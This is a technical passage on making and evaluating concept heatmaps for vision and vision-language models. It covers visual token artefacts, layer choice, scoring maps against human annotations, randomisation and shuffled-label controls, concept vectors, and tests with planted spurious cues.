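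A larger group of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, about 30% of the total, attracts little attention. Fan and colleagues call these dead tokens because they are nearly the same in every image, with an average similarity above 0.98. Deleting them raised the benchmark average from 52.7 to 53.7, mainly by improving scores for locating objects. Deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. On a concept map made from the language model's input, about three in ten squares would therefore have almost the same colour in every image. Fan and colleagues did not find such tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.

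### Text before the image

Text before the image can also change a visual token's concept scores. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* measures this in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, using synthetic images of coloured shapes. The researchers computed a direction for each colour and shape from images with no text before them, then took the dot products of each object's tokens with these directions under different prompts.

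Compared with a prompt that simply described the objects, a prompt to focus on shape raised the scores for each object's true shape, and a prompt to focus on colour raised the scores for its true colour. Scores also rose when the prompt did not name the property. In images of two overlapping objects, a request to describe the object in front or the one behind raised the scores for that object's colour and shape. When the prompt asked what was to the left or right of another shape, the scores for the object it asked about rose mostly in the late layers.

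The researchers also scored every image for colours and shapes it did not contain. These scores barely changed with the overlapping objects, and with the left-right questions they changed much less than the scores for the colours and shapes that were present. A prompt therefore doesn't make the heatmaps redder for every concept. But the prompts did not name the absent colours and shapes, so these controls don't show whether "look for a person" would raise the "person" scores in an image of an empty street.

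In a separate test, the researchers trained classifiers to tell from an object's tokens whether the prompt asked about that object. The classifiers worked well from the middle layers on, but did no better than chance when the text before the image was empty, described all the objects, or described three objects that were not there. Mentioning objects in the text was therefore not enough for the classifiers to work.

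The changes in late layers seem to affect the answer. When the researchers froze the tokens of the object the question asked about from a given layer onwards, the model's preference for the right colour over the other object's colour shrank, even when the freeze began in the last few layers. However, freezing stops every change to those tokens, not just the rise in concept scores.

The effect may differ in photographs, since the concept scores come only from simple shapes and colours. It is still a good reason to keep the text before the image identical when comparing maps, and to quote that text, including any system message, in the caption.

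### Choosing a layer

Maps from early encoder layers are the easiest to trust for location, because tokens have mixed less and the long vectors have not yet formed. Those vectors formed about halfway through OpenCLIP's base version and somewhat earlier in the largest DINOv2 model. In LLaVA's CLIP encoder, dead tokens separate from the rest around layer 21 of 24. A plot of token vector lengths by layer shows where the split occurs in a given model, and the layer just before it is a sensible choice for mapping where something is.

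Many concepts are not yet present in visual tokens at early layers. Colour and texture need little context, but a patch of a mouth may only register as "sad" after its token has taken in information from the rest of the face. Object names also tend to appear later. Fan and colleagues found the vocabulary entries closest to each visual token inside an object's annotated box. At the language model's input, the object's label was among the closest entries for only about 2% of these tokens. The share rose to around 10% after layer 7 and then levelled off. This is a strict test, since a box includes some background and the label is only one of several possible words, but it suggests that maps made with word directions will be sparse at any layer and nearly empty at the input.

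For such concepts, the middle of the language model is a reasonable compromise, because object labels are about as easy to read there as in any other layer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that the tokens still carry traces of their position when they leave the connector. Together with strong signals at the corners of the image, these traces are enough for the language model to work out approximate rows and a grid. In PVT, however, a classifier recovered the position of high-norm tokens perfectly, but their pixels were reconstructed less accurately than those of ordinary tokens. A recoverable position is therefore only a minimum requirement, and the sinks still need masking.

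Attention maps also change most with the question in the middle layers. In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) asked three questions about one photograph. The first and last layers of the language model attended to nearly the same spots each time, while the middle layers attended to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to the clock for a question about the time.

Late layers may suit researchers studying what a model has inferred about an image, but their maps are the least reliable for showing where a concept appears. Showing an early map next to a late one helps readers interpret the location. If a patch of wall is dark on the early map and bright on the late one, information about the concept probably reached it from elsewhere. For a patch of face on a "sadness" map, the same change could just mean that the model does not recognise the expression until the later layers.

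## Comparing maps with human annotations

Researchers usually check whether a map highlights the right place by comparing it with outlines that people have drawn around objects. This gives a single number that makes methods easy to rank, but the number depends on the threshold, the kind of annotation and where objects tend to appear in photographs.

### Turning a map into a score

An outline gives a mask, which is the set G of patches that lie on the object. To compare a map with it, a researcher picks a threshold and collects all patches that score above it into a second set, M. Two measures of the overlap are common:

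IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

F1 = 2 |M ∩ G| / (|M| + |G|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. F1 is the measure used earlier for detecting concepts in whole images, applied here to patches. Both run from 0 to 1, and for a single image F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.67. A paper that reports F1 can therefore seem to have better maps than one that reports IoU, even when the maps match the annotations equally well.

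The threshold can limit the score however well the map locates the object. If a map highlights the top 30% of patches and the object covers 5% of the image, the IoU is at most 5/30, or about 0.17, even when every object patch is highlighted.

The pointing game avoids thresholds. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring patch lies on the object, and reports the share of hits. The rest of the map has no effect on the score, so a map with one bright patch on a dog's ear and a map that covers the whole dog get the same result.

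In some datasets, annotators mark a point, such as the centre of a bird's wing, instead of drawing an outline. A researcher can then check whether the map's peak falls within a set distance of the point, or whether the point falls inside the highlighted region.

### A map that ignores the picture

Photographers tend to put things in the middle of the frame, so a map that highlights the center can match human annotations without containing any information about the image. The table shows the scores of one such map on three invented photographs, each divided into a grid of 6 by 6 patches. The map always highlights the central block of 4 by 4 patches, with its peak at row 3, column 3.

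| Object | Patches on object | Overlap | IoU | F1 | Peak on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the middle, 3 wide and 4 high | 12 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Sofa, 4 by 4, one column right of centre | 16 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Bird in the corner, 2 by 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Average | | | 0.47 | 0.57 | 67% |

A fixed central map, identical for every concept and photograph, reaches an F1 of 0.57, which would be respectable for a real method. Papers that test on real images should therefore also report this map's score on the same images.

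Scoring a map against the wrong object also helps. If a photograph contains a dog and a sofa, the "dog" map should overlap the dog more than the sofa, and the "sofa" map should do the reverse. The central map is identical for both concepts, so it can pass only one of these two tests.

### Everyday objects in COCO

Goldberg and colleagues scored attribution maps from nine methods against human masks. They compared the general concept direction with an image-specific target, the average of the image's highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the average F1 on COCO for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with directions from linear classifiers. The last row gives the results of scoring each token directly against the target, as a concept map does.

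| Method | General direction | Image-specific target |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| CALM | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| MFABA | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Direct scoring | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The image-specific target was at least as good as the general direction for all nine attribution methods, but the average gain was only 0.03, and several of the differences were within the margin of error. The "person" map that spread over jars and pans shows how the general direction can fail. Each highlighted jar lowers the F1 score because it lies outside the person's outline.

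Direct scoring with the general direction beat every attribution method in the table. This result favors concept maps, which also take much less computation. With direct scoring, the image-specific target did much worse than the general one, possibly because that target, an average of a few tokens, also contains what all tokens in the image have in common and so separates them less well.

The advantage of direct scoring depends on the dataset. On Pascal, the same model's concept maps scored 0.59, while the best attribution maps scored 0.72. On the surface materials in OpenSurfaces, the scores were 0.31 and 0.68, respectively. With CLIP, concept maps scored higher than attribution maps on both COCO and Pascal but again scored lower on materials. Concept maps that outline people well may therefore locate materials such as wood poorly.

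All the test images contained the concept and had at least one token above the detection threshold. The scores therefore don't measure how often a map highlights regions when the concept is absent, and they exclude images that contain the concept but have no token above the threshold.

### Bird attributes

Masks of whole objects cannot test a map for a concept as specific as "grey leg". Two studies tested maps for such concepts with the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has about 11,800 photographs of 200 species, labels for attributes such as wing colour, and marked points for body parts. Both examined concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first score named concepts and then predict the species from those scores.

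Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, learned a direction for each attribute from features averaged over whole images. They then made concept maps by scoring the features at each image location along that direction. On a photograph of a white-breasted nuthatch, the "grey leg" map covered the whole bird. In another example, the "blue crown" map highlighted an area around the leg.

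To measure this, they highlighted a fixed share of each image and checked whether the marked point for the corresponding body part fell inside the highlighted area. They could match 89 of the 112 attributes to a body part. The table shows results for the top attribute in each image, ranked by either its contribution to the predicted species or its concept score. The second column gives the expected result for a region chosen at random.

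| Share of image highlighted | Random region | Top attribute by contribution | Top attribute by concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

The maps did only slightly better than random regions. A fixed central region would probably also beat random ones, because birds are rarely at the edge of the photographs.

Aysel and colleagues point to correlations between attributes to explain the low scores. A concept direction can also capture attributes that often occur with the one it is named after. Missing attributes do not seem to be a sufficient explanation. The attribute that contributed most was present in only 49% of the images, and a map has no correct place to highlight a blue crown on a bird without one. But the attribute with the highest concept score was present in 84% of the images, and its maps were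 hardly better placed.

One reason to doubt a concept heatmap is that the network may mix information between locations. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a network in which each feature depends only on a 33-by-33-pixel square of a 224-pixel-wide image. An attribute's score is its highest match over all squares, so they could trace every score to the square that produced it.

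They trained this model separately on two kinds of label. Class-level labels, which are standard for CUB, give every photograph of a species the same attributes, even if a wing or leg is hidden. Instance-level labels record what an annotator saw in each photograph. The two kinds agree in only about 82% of cases. The next table shows how often the peak for an attribute fell within about 34 pixels of the right body part.

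| Body part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All attributes | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With class-level labels, the model often scored wing and body attributes from the bird's head. The training task can explain this: if every photograph of a species has the label "yellow wing", the model only has to recognise the species to get the label right, and the head is the easiest part to recognise it by. The model matched 90% of the class-level labels, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

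Instance-level labels moved many peaks to the right part, although results for tails and legs remained very poor. Saralajew and colleagues also ran a stricter test with pairs of attributes that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The peak was closer to its own part than to the other one in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, where chance is 50%. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from peaks that moved to the right general area without identifying the right part.

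These classifiers are much simpler than a vision-language model, so their exact numbers do not apply to such models. The labels probably have a similar effect in both, because concept directions also often come from labels for whole images.

### Segmentation scores

Segmentation is a harder test because it requires a category for every pixel. Researchers compute the IoU for each category over the whole dataset, then average these values to get the mean IoU, usually given as a percentage.

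Liu and colleagues tested TraceCLIP on eight segmentation benchmarks without any training on masks. TraceCLIP uses each patch's contribution to the class token to set how much information patches share. The table compares it with plain CLIP and three earlier methods that also leave CLIP's weights unchanged. All use CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. The first two columns of numbers are averages over several datasets, and the last two are for Pascal VOC alone.

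| Method | Five benchmarks without background | Three benchmarks with background | Pascal VOC without background | Pascal VOC with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.6 | 9.8 | 41.8 | 16.2 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 27.7 | 74.9 | 38.8 |
| SCLIP | 37.1 | 40.0 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| NACLIP | 38.2 | 41.4 | 79.7 | 58.9 |
| TraceCLIP | 39.8 | 42.7 | 83.1 | 58.8 |

The two Pascal VOC columns are the most relevant to concept maps. Without a background category, a method only has to find the best match among 20 object names for each pixel, so a weak match for "dog" is enough if "cat" and "sofa" match even less. With a background category, it also has to identify whether the pixel shows any of these objects, and TraceCLIP's score drops by 24 points. A map for a single concept always requires this second step, so the lower score is the better guide.

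Much of TraceCLIP's score also comes from processing the initial patch scores further. Matching each patch's contribution directly with the category names gave an average of 25.6 on the five benchmarks without background. Spreading information between related patches raised the average to 39.8. The final segmentation can therefore be much better than the map of raw scores a researcher would inspect.

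The peaks of the raw contributions are still fairly well placed. On COCO, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the named object's box 65.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for CLIP's final patch vectors. A box is an easier target than an outline, since its corners usually contain background. Even when the peak is well placed, the object's patches may match another name better. When Liu and colleagues averaged the contributions inside each box, the closest category name was correct only 43.1% of the time.

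For models that write text, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki scored logit lens maps on RefCOCO, where the task is to find the object that a phrase describes, such as "a woman in a blue shirt". They reported cumulative IoU, which divides the total intersection over all images by the total union, so large objects count for more.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4 | 63.2 |
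| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with the added patch objective | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| The same, with outlines drawn by SAM | 75.4 | 80.1 |

The patch objective described earlier added about 6 points to ordinary fine-tuning. On RefCOCOg, a related dataset, it added 9 points for LLaVA and 11 for Qwen. The last row adds SAM, a separate segmentation model that receives a box based on the map and draws its own outline. With SAM, Qwen comes close to PSALM, a model built for segmentation, which scored 83.6. But the 9 points SAM adds are not evidence about Qwen's visual tokens, since the map is the same with or without SAM.

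The original models' scores are surprisingly high, given how rarely the logit lens identifies the right object. Neo and colleagues checked how often the top word for a patch on a fairly large COCO object was the object's name. Even at the best layer for each image, the share was 23.7% in LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller relative of the model in the table. Both results can hold because a thresholded map only needs "cat" to be more probable on the cat than elsewhere, even if it is never the top word. Overlap with a mask is therefore weak evidence that the model represents those patches as "cat".

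### What overlap leaves undecided

A map can overlap an object well even if the concept score depends on just one part of the object, or on something that usually appears with it. A coarse annotation can easily hide this, as the bird models show. With a tolerance of about 34 pixels, instance-level labels led to better placement than class-level labels. When Saralajew and colleagues raised the tolerance to half the image width, both models scored 0.946. A mask of the whole bird would have the same weakness, because a peak on the head for "yellow wing" would count as a hit.

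The same problem arises with ordinary objects. Suppose a "doctor" direction responds only to stethoscopes. An annotator who outlines a doctor will normally include the stethoscope, so the peak falls inside the mask and the map scores a hit in the pointing game. If attention has also carried information about the stethoscope to the patches of the coat and face, the map may cover the whole doctor and get a high IoU. The failure shows up only in images of a doctor without a stethoscope or of a stethoscope on an empty table.

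Poor overlap is just as ambiguous, because the map may accurately show that the model uses the wrong evidence. In the bird model with class-level labels, when the map for "yellow wing" peaks on the head, the score was computed from the head. Saralajew and colleagues checked this by blurring the body part that each attribute belongs to. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755 on average, but those of other attributes by only 0.135. Judged against the annotations, a peak on the head is an error if the map is supposed to show the wing, but it correctly shows why the model gave "yellow wing" a high score.

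Overlap with human annotations is a risky target for improving maps, because smoothing a map or snapping it to the nearest outline can raise its IoU while hiding evidence that the direction represents the wrong thing. For example, if the "person" map spreads over jars and pans, trimming it to the person's outline would make the map look right without changing the direction.

Overlap with human annotations is still useful for choosing between layers or directions when the goal is to find objects. A low score is also worth investigating, because it means that either the map is inaccurate or the model uses different evidence from what the annotator expected. To find out which, researchers have to change the image or the model.

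### Concepts without a location

Both bird studies had to leave out attributes such as overall size and shape, because these do not belong to any one body part. Their scores therefore cover only concepts with an obvious location, which are the easiest to map.

The number of objects in a picture is a simple example of a concept with no obvious region to annotate. In a photograph of several apples, Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches, possibly referring to the count. It isn't clear that this is the wrong place, because no single apple contains the number of apples, and a mask of all the apples would be as arbitrary as a mask of the whole picture. When the researchers ablated the tokens at these patches, the model's description did not change, so the number words may be a by-product of processing.

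"Sadness" is harder still to annotate. In a photograph of a funeral, one annotator might outline the faces, another the bowed heads and shoulders, and a third the coffin, while a fourth might include the rain. All of them could defend their choice, because the word can refer to what a person feels, how they show it, what caused it or the mood of the picture. Close-up photographs of faces avoid this ambiguity because they leave only the face to highlight. A mask of the mouth and brow is then reasonable, but it covers only one of these meanings, the sad expression.

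Even a careful annotator may find no region to outline for "danger". If a toddler is standing near the edge of a cliff, the danger depends on the distance between them. Neither is dangerous alone, and the patches between them show only grass. The most important feature of the scene could be the absence of a railing, which an annotator can't outline.

Researchers can ask several people to mark the same image and measure how well their masks agree. If the masks have an average pairwise IoU of 0.3, a map with an average IoU of 0.3 against them agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. With that much disagreement, a score of 0.6 against one person's mask would be little evidence that the map matches human annotations in general.

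It may be more informative to use masks for things that have a location, such as faces, and report how many of the bright patches fall on each. For example, a researcher might find that 50% of the brightest patches on "sadness" maps lie on faces, 20% on hands and 5% on coffins, and compare these shares with how much of the image area each covers. This describes what the direction responds to without assuming that one answer is correct.

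People may agree more readily on whether a change makes a scene safe than on where to outline the danger. Most would say that moving a toddler ten metres back from a drop removes the danger, even if they could not say which patches had contained it. A "danger" direction that works should therefore give the edited picture a lower score than the original, regardless of which patches were bright in the original's heatmap.

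## Controls with known answers

Because it is hard to say which patches a "danger" map should highlight, researchers can use controls whose results are easier to predict. They can remove something the map depends on, such as the model's training, and check whether the map changes as expected. They can also build images for which they know in advance which patches the map should highlight.

### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

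In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector uses no trained model, so a map can look convincing and still contain no information about the model. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back. The second trains the same network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. A map that reflects what the model learned should change in both tests.

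Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values (measured from a baseline), so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise. Tests of this kind on red and blue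 maps should therefore compare signed scores, because two maps can have the same outline but different red areas.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned whether failing a sanity check shows that a saliency method is insensitive to the model. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in its image, so a random network's map may highlight it because nothing else is there. A trained network's map should highlight it too. The maps then match because of the task, even if the method is sensitive to the model.

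To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a random network and a trained one should highlight different things. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, therefore passed this one, as did plain gradients. The evidence is less systematic than the 2018 study's because it consists of example maps.

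A failed test therefore counts against a particular combination of method, network and task, as Chaszczewicz also concludes. Passing is also weak evidence, because the redesigned tasks no longer separated a crude method from a better one. For this kind of reason, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only to complement other tests. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), maps from pretrained Vision Transformers generally changed a lot when the researchers randomised the weights. But most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when they scrambled the input's pixels, which destroys any recognisable object.

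### Four controls for a concept map

A concept map depends on both a model and a direction, and the direction is much easier to replace. Each control below should use the same layer, baseline and colour limits as the original map.

**A random direction of equal length** exposes patterns that come from the hidden states and have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the patches of a dog have similar hidden states, which differ from those of the background by a vector g. Along a random direction r, the dog's score differs from the background's by r · g. This is positive for about half of all random directions, which therefore make the dog redder than the background. With per-image scaling, the result can look as vivid as a real "dog" map, so a neat outline alone is not evidence for the label.

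One random map is not enough for a comparison. A researcher could draw 99 random directions, compute how much each one's map overlaps the dog's mask, and check whether the real direction's map overlaps it more than all of them. If the real direction were no better than a random one, it would beat all 99 only one time in 100.

This is still an easy test to pass. A direction for "water" would beat nearly all random directions at finding boats in photographs where the boats and the water are surrounded by land. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so in a model with 5,120 dimensions the typical cosine is about 0.014. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, concludes that such a random baseline measures the number of dimensions more than anything about the concept.

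The researcher can **relearn the direction from shuffled labels** by randomly assigning "boat" and "no boat" to the same example images and repeating the original procedure. If the labels belong to whole images, all patches of an image must share a label. Patches from the same image resemble one another, so shuffling their labels independently makes the control too easy to pass.

Shuffled labels are a harder baseline than random directions. A random direction weights all dimensions equally on average, but a difference of means between two random groups typically weights each dimension in proportion to how much the hidden states vary along it. Directions computed from shuffled labels will therefore respond to high-norm tokens and other strong patterns if the real procedure tends to do so.

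The control also exposes overfitting by a linear classifier. In 5,120 dimensions, a classifier can almost always separate 200 images perfectly, whatever their labels. Only accuracy on new images, not on the training images, can therefore show that the classifier learned a real pattern. The control can't detect whether the classifier learned something that often appears with the concept, such as water instead of boats, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both.

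**One control is to map a concept that is absent from the image.** A "giraffe" map of a kitchen should have no strong red region. If it does, the likely causes are per-image scaling, a poor baseline or high-norm tokens. However, a direction that responds mainly to savannah would also pass this test, because a kitchen has no savannah in it. A photograph of a savannah without giraffes is a much better test because it would expose such a direction.

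**Randomising the model** shows whether the map depends on what the model learned. The randomisation has to include the mapped layer or earlier ones, because a concept map doesn't use any later layers. Starting at the output, as in the 2018 tests, would therefore produce a long run of identical maps that don't test the method.

The researcher also has to relearn the concept's direction in the randomised model. The old direction would be arbitrary there, so the map would change even if the procedure responded only to colour. An untrained network still passes on a lot of information about the pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) extracted concepts from a ResNet-50 with random weights and found that they differed drastically from those of trained models and were based mainly on colour histograms. A "sky" map that survives randomisation may therefore show little more than blue pixels, though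 a map for the concept "blue" would be expected to survive.

### A direction that passes all four

Passing these controls is necessary but not sufficient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about the 2018 tests, which a method can pass while being uninformative for the task at hand. The earlier "boat" direction, boat + 0.8 water, shows how this can happen.

A direction for "boat" can pass all four controls and still respond to water. In a photograph of a boat on a lake surrounded by forest, the boat's patches score 1, the water 0.8 and the trees 0. Random directions and directions learned from shuffled labels will rarely separate the boat from the trees this well. The map stays neutral on a photograph of a kitchen. When the direction is relearned in a randomised model, it loses whatever depended on training.

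A picture of an empty sea or of a boat on a trailer would reveal the problem. But a researcher would have to suspect that water is the cause before looking for such pictures, and no step in the controls would suggest this.

### Concept vectors on images built to order

Nicolson and colleagues generated a dataset called Elements because it is hard to know, in photographs, how concepts are related and which ones a classifier needs. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. Its classes are combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", so a classifier has to represent the properties to do well. Their convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on validation images.

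They usually trained 30 concept vectors for each property and layer, each with a different random set of counterexamples. They then computed Kim and colleagues' score, the share of a class's images whose class score rises when their activations move along the vector. The baseline score, from vectors trained to separate two sets of random images, was usually close to 0.5.

**Layers disagreed.** Classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer used. Even so, the "cross" vectors seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" in the fourth layer and lower it in the fifth. To measure how common this was, Nicolson and colleagues took the share p of layers in which a concept scored above the baseline and computed

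consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|.

A value of 1 means that the effect has the same sign in every layer, and 0.5 means that it has the same sign in three quarters of them. The average was 0.84 over 690 concept-class pairs in Elements, and 0.87 over 96 pairs in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. However, 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% of those in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Let f be the part of the network between two layers. For a push u in the earlier layer to match a push v in the later one for every input a, the network has to satisfy

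f(a + u) = f(a) + v.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats every u. Even a single ReLU does not meet this requirement, because adding 1 to an input of 1 raises its output by 1, while adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at 0.

Vectors from different layers still had more similar effects than random vectors did. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that vectors from different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated images to match the "car" vectors of the ResNet-50, those from early layers produced box-like shapes and those from later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. Two "car" maps from different layers can therefore differ without either being wrong.

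**Associated concepts became entangled.** Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a simpler dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept.

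The small association was enough to produce a misleadingly high score for "red" in the class "striped triangles", where colour is irrelevant. This happened in the version where only triangles could be red. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used red. But every red striped object in this dataset is a striped triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Testing the network on a red striped square, which the dataset excludes, would have settled whether it used red.

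The vectors for colours that never occur on the same object had negative cosine similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". On a concept map, a strongly negative score for "red" could therefore indicate a green object, while a grey object would score closer to zero.

The counterexamples can also create an association. Using skin images, Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels against images labelled as having neither. Although the two concepts are opposites, the "regular" vector was more similar to the "irregular" vector (0.11) than to that of any other concept. This pattern disappeared when random images were the counterexamples, but many of the medical vectors were barely more accurate than chance.

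The position of the stripes in the example images affected the results. When they appeared only on the left, the resulting vector had most of its weight on the left of the layer. For the class "striped triangles on the left", these vectors got high scores, while vectors from examples with stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the baseline. These results are correct for this class, but it would be a problem if someone labelled the vector "stripes" without noticing where the stripes had been.

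Unlike those vectors, the direction behind a concept map has no separate weights for each location, but position can still get in through the tokens themselves. Suppose a token's hidden state is the sum of its content and a vector for its position. If the people in the examples mostly stand in the middle, the difference of means includes

(average position vector of person patches) − (average position vector of other patches).

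Patches in the middle will then score somewhat higher for "person" in every image. Averaging the map over many photographs without people would show a faint red centre. Nicolson and colleagues also found that scores depended somewhat on position in a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) they fine-tuned on Elements, although they varied much less than in a ResNet-50.

Randomly flipping the example images is a simple way to counter a left-right or top-bottom bias. It made the skin-image vectors for "dark borders" more accurate, but much of their unevenness remained, so balanced examples do not guarantee a balanced vector. Flipping also does not correct a bias towards the centre.

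Later work has tried to fix these problems. *GCAV* (2025) aligns the concept vectors from different layers and fuses them into one. This made scores vary much less between layers and located concepts more accurately in the paper's example maps. However, the lower variation is partly a result of the fusing itself, and the fused vector can still contain a correlated concept that was present in every layer. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measures entanglement as the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the vectors of all the other concepts in the set. This measure can detect entanglement between "red" and "triangle" only if the set includes both.

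### Planted cues

A stricter control deliberately trains a model to rely on a misleading cue, then checks whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, a hospital tag marked the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

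To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images from other classes. A model counted as relying on it if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class. For a normal model, that share had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

The next table shows how closely attribution maps of tagged images resembled a map of the tag alone. The measure is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

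| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, normal model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the model used it or ignored it, so a radiologist who saw a bright tag on one of them could not safely conclude that the model had used it. For the dog images, the normal model's plain gradient map resembled the tag slightly more than the map from the model that used the tag.

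Concept vectors did better on this point. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, Kim and colleagues' method detected both, and it gave no false positives on normal models. It failed to detect the blur. When the list of concepts did not include the cue, the scores for the other concepts were too similar in the two kinds of model to reveal a problem.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found more false alarms when the cue was correlated with the diagnosis in the audit images. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope-lens artefact, so the model could not have learned to rely on it. They then audited the model on images where the artefact appeared mostly with melanoma. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artefact's share of the total importance given by linear classifiers rose to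 as much as 12%. An equal share among the 18 concepts and classes would have been under 6%. Two kinds of concept vector also gave the artefact a substantial share.

The paper's own method measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the others, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. In models that had learned the cue to different degrees, its share of the output rose to as much as 43%.

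The artefact was present in the early layers of both the clean model and a model that relied on it, but the clean model filtered it out a few layers before the output. A concept map made from an early layer could therefore mark the artefact accurately in both models, and only the later layers would show a difference. Rane and colleagues' method does not produce maps, and it also needs someone to name the concepts. But it measures how much variation the named concepts leave unexplained, which can be a sign that the list is incomplete.

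### Do explanations help people find the cue?

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible misleading cues. They saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, the most influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

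| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, model uses cue | Told, normal model | Told, model uses cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the cues did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they may have raised some doubt. The only group that rejected the model had been told what to look for and saw concept scores.

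*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and it contributes a common measure for comparing types of explanation. The ratings above measure whether a person will notice the cue, not whether the explanation contains a trace of it.

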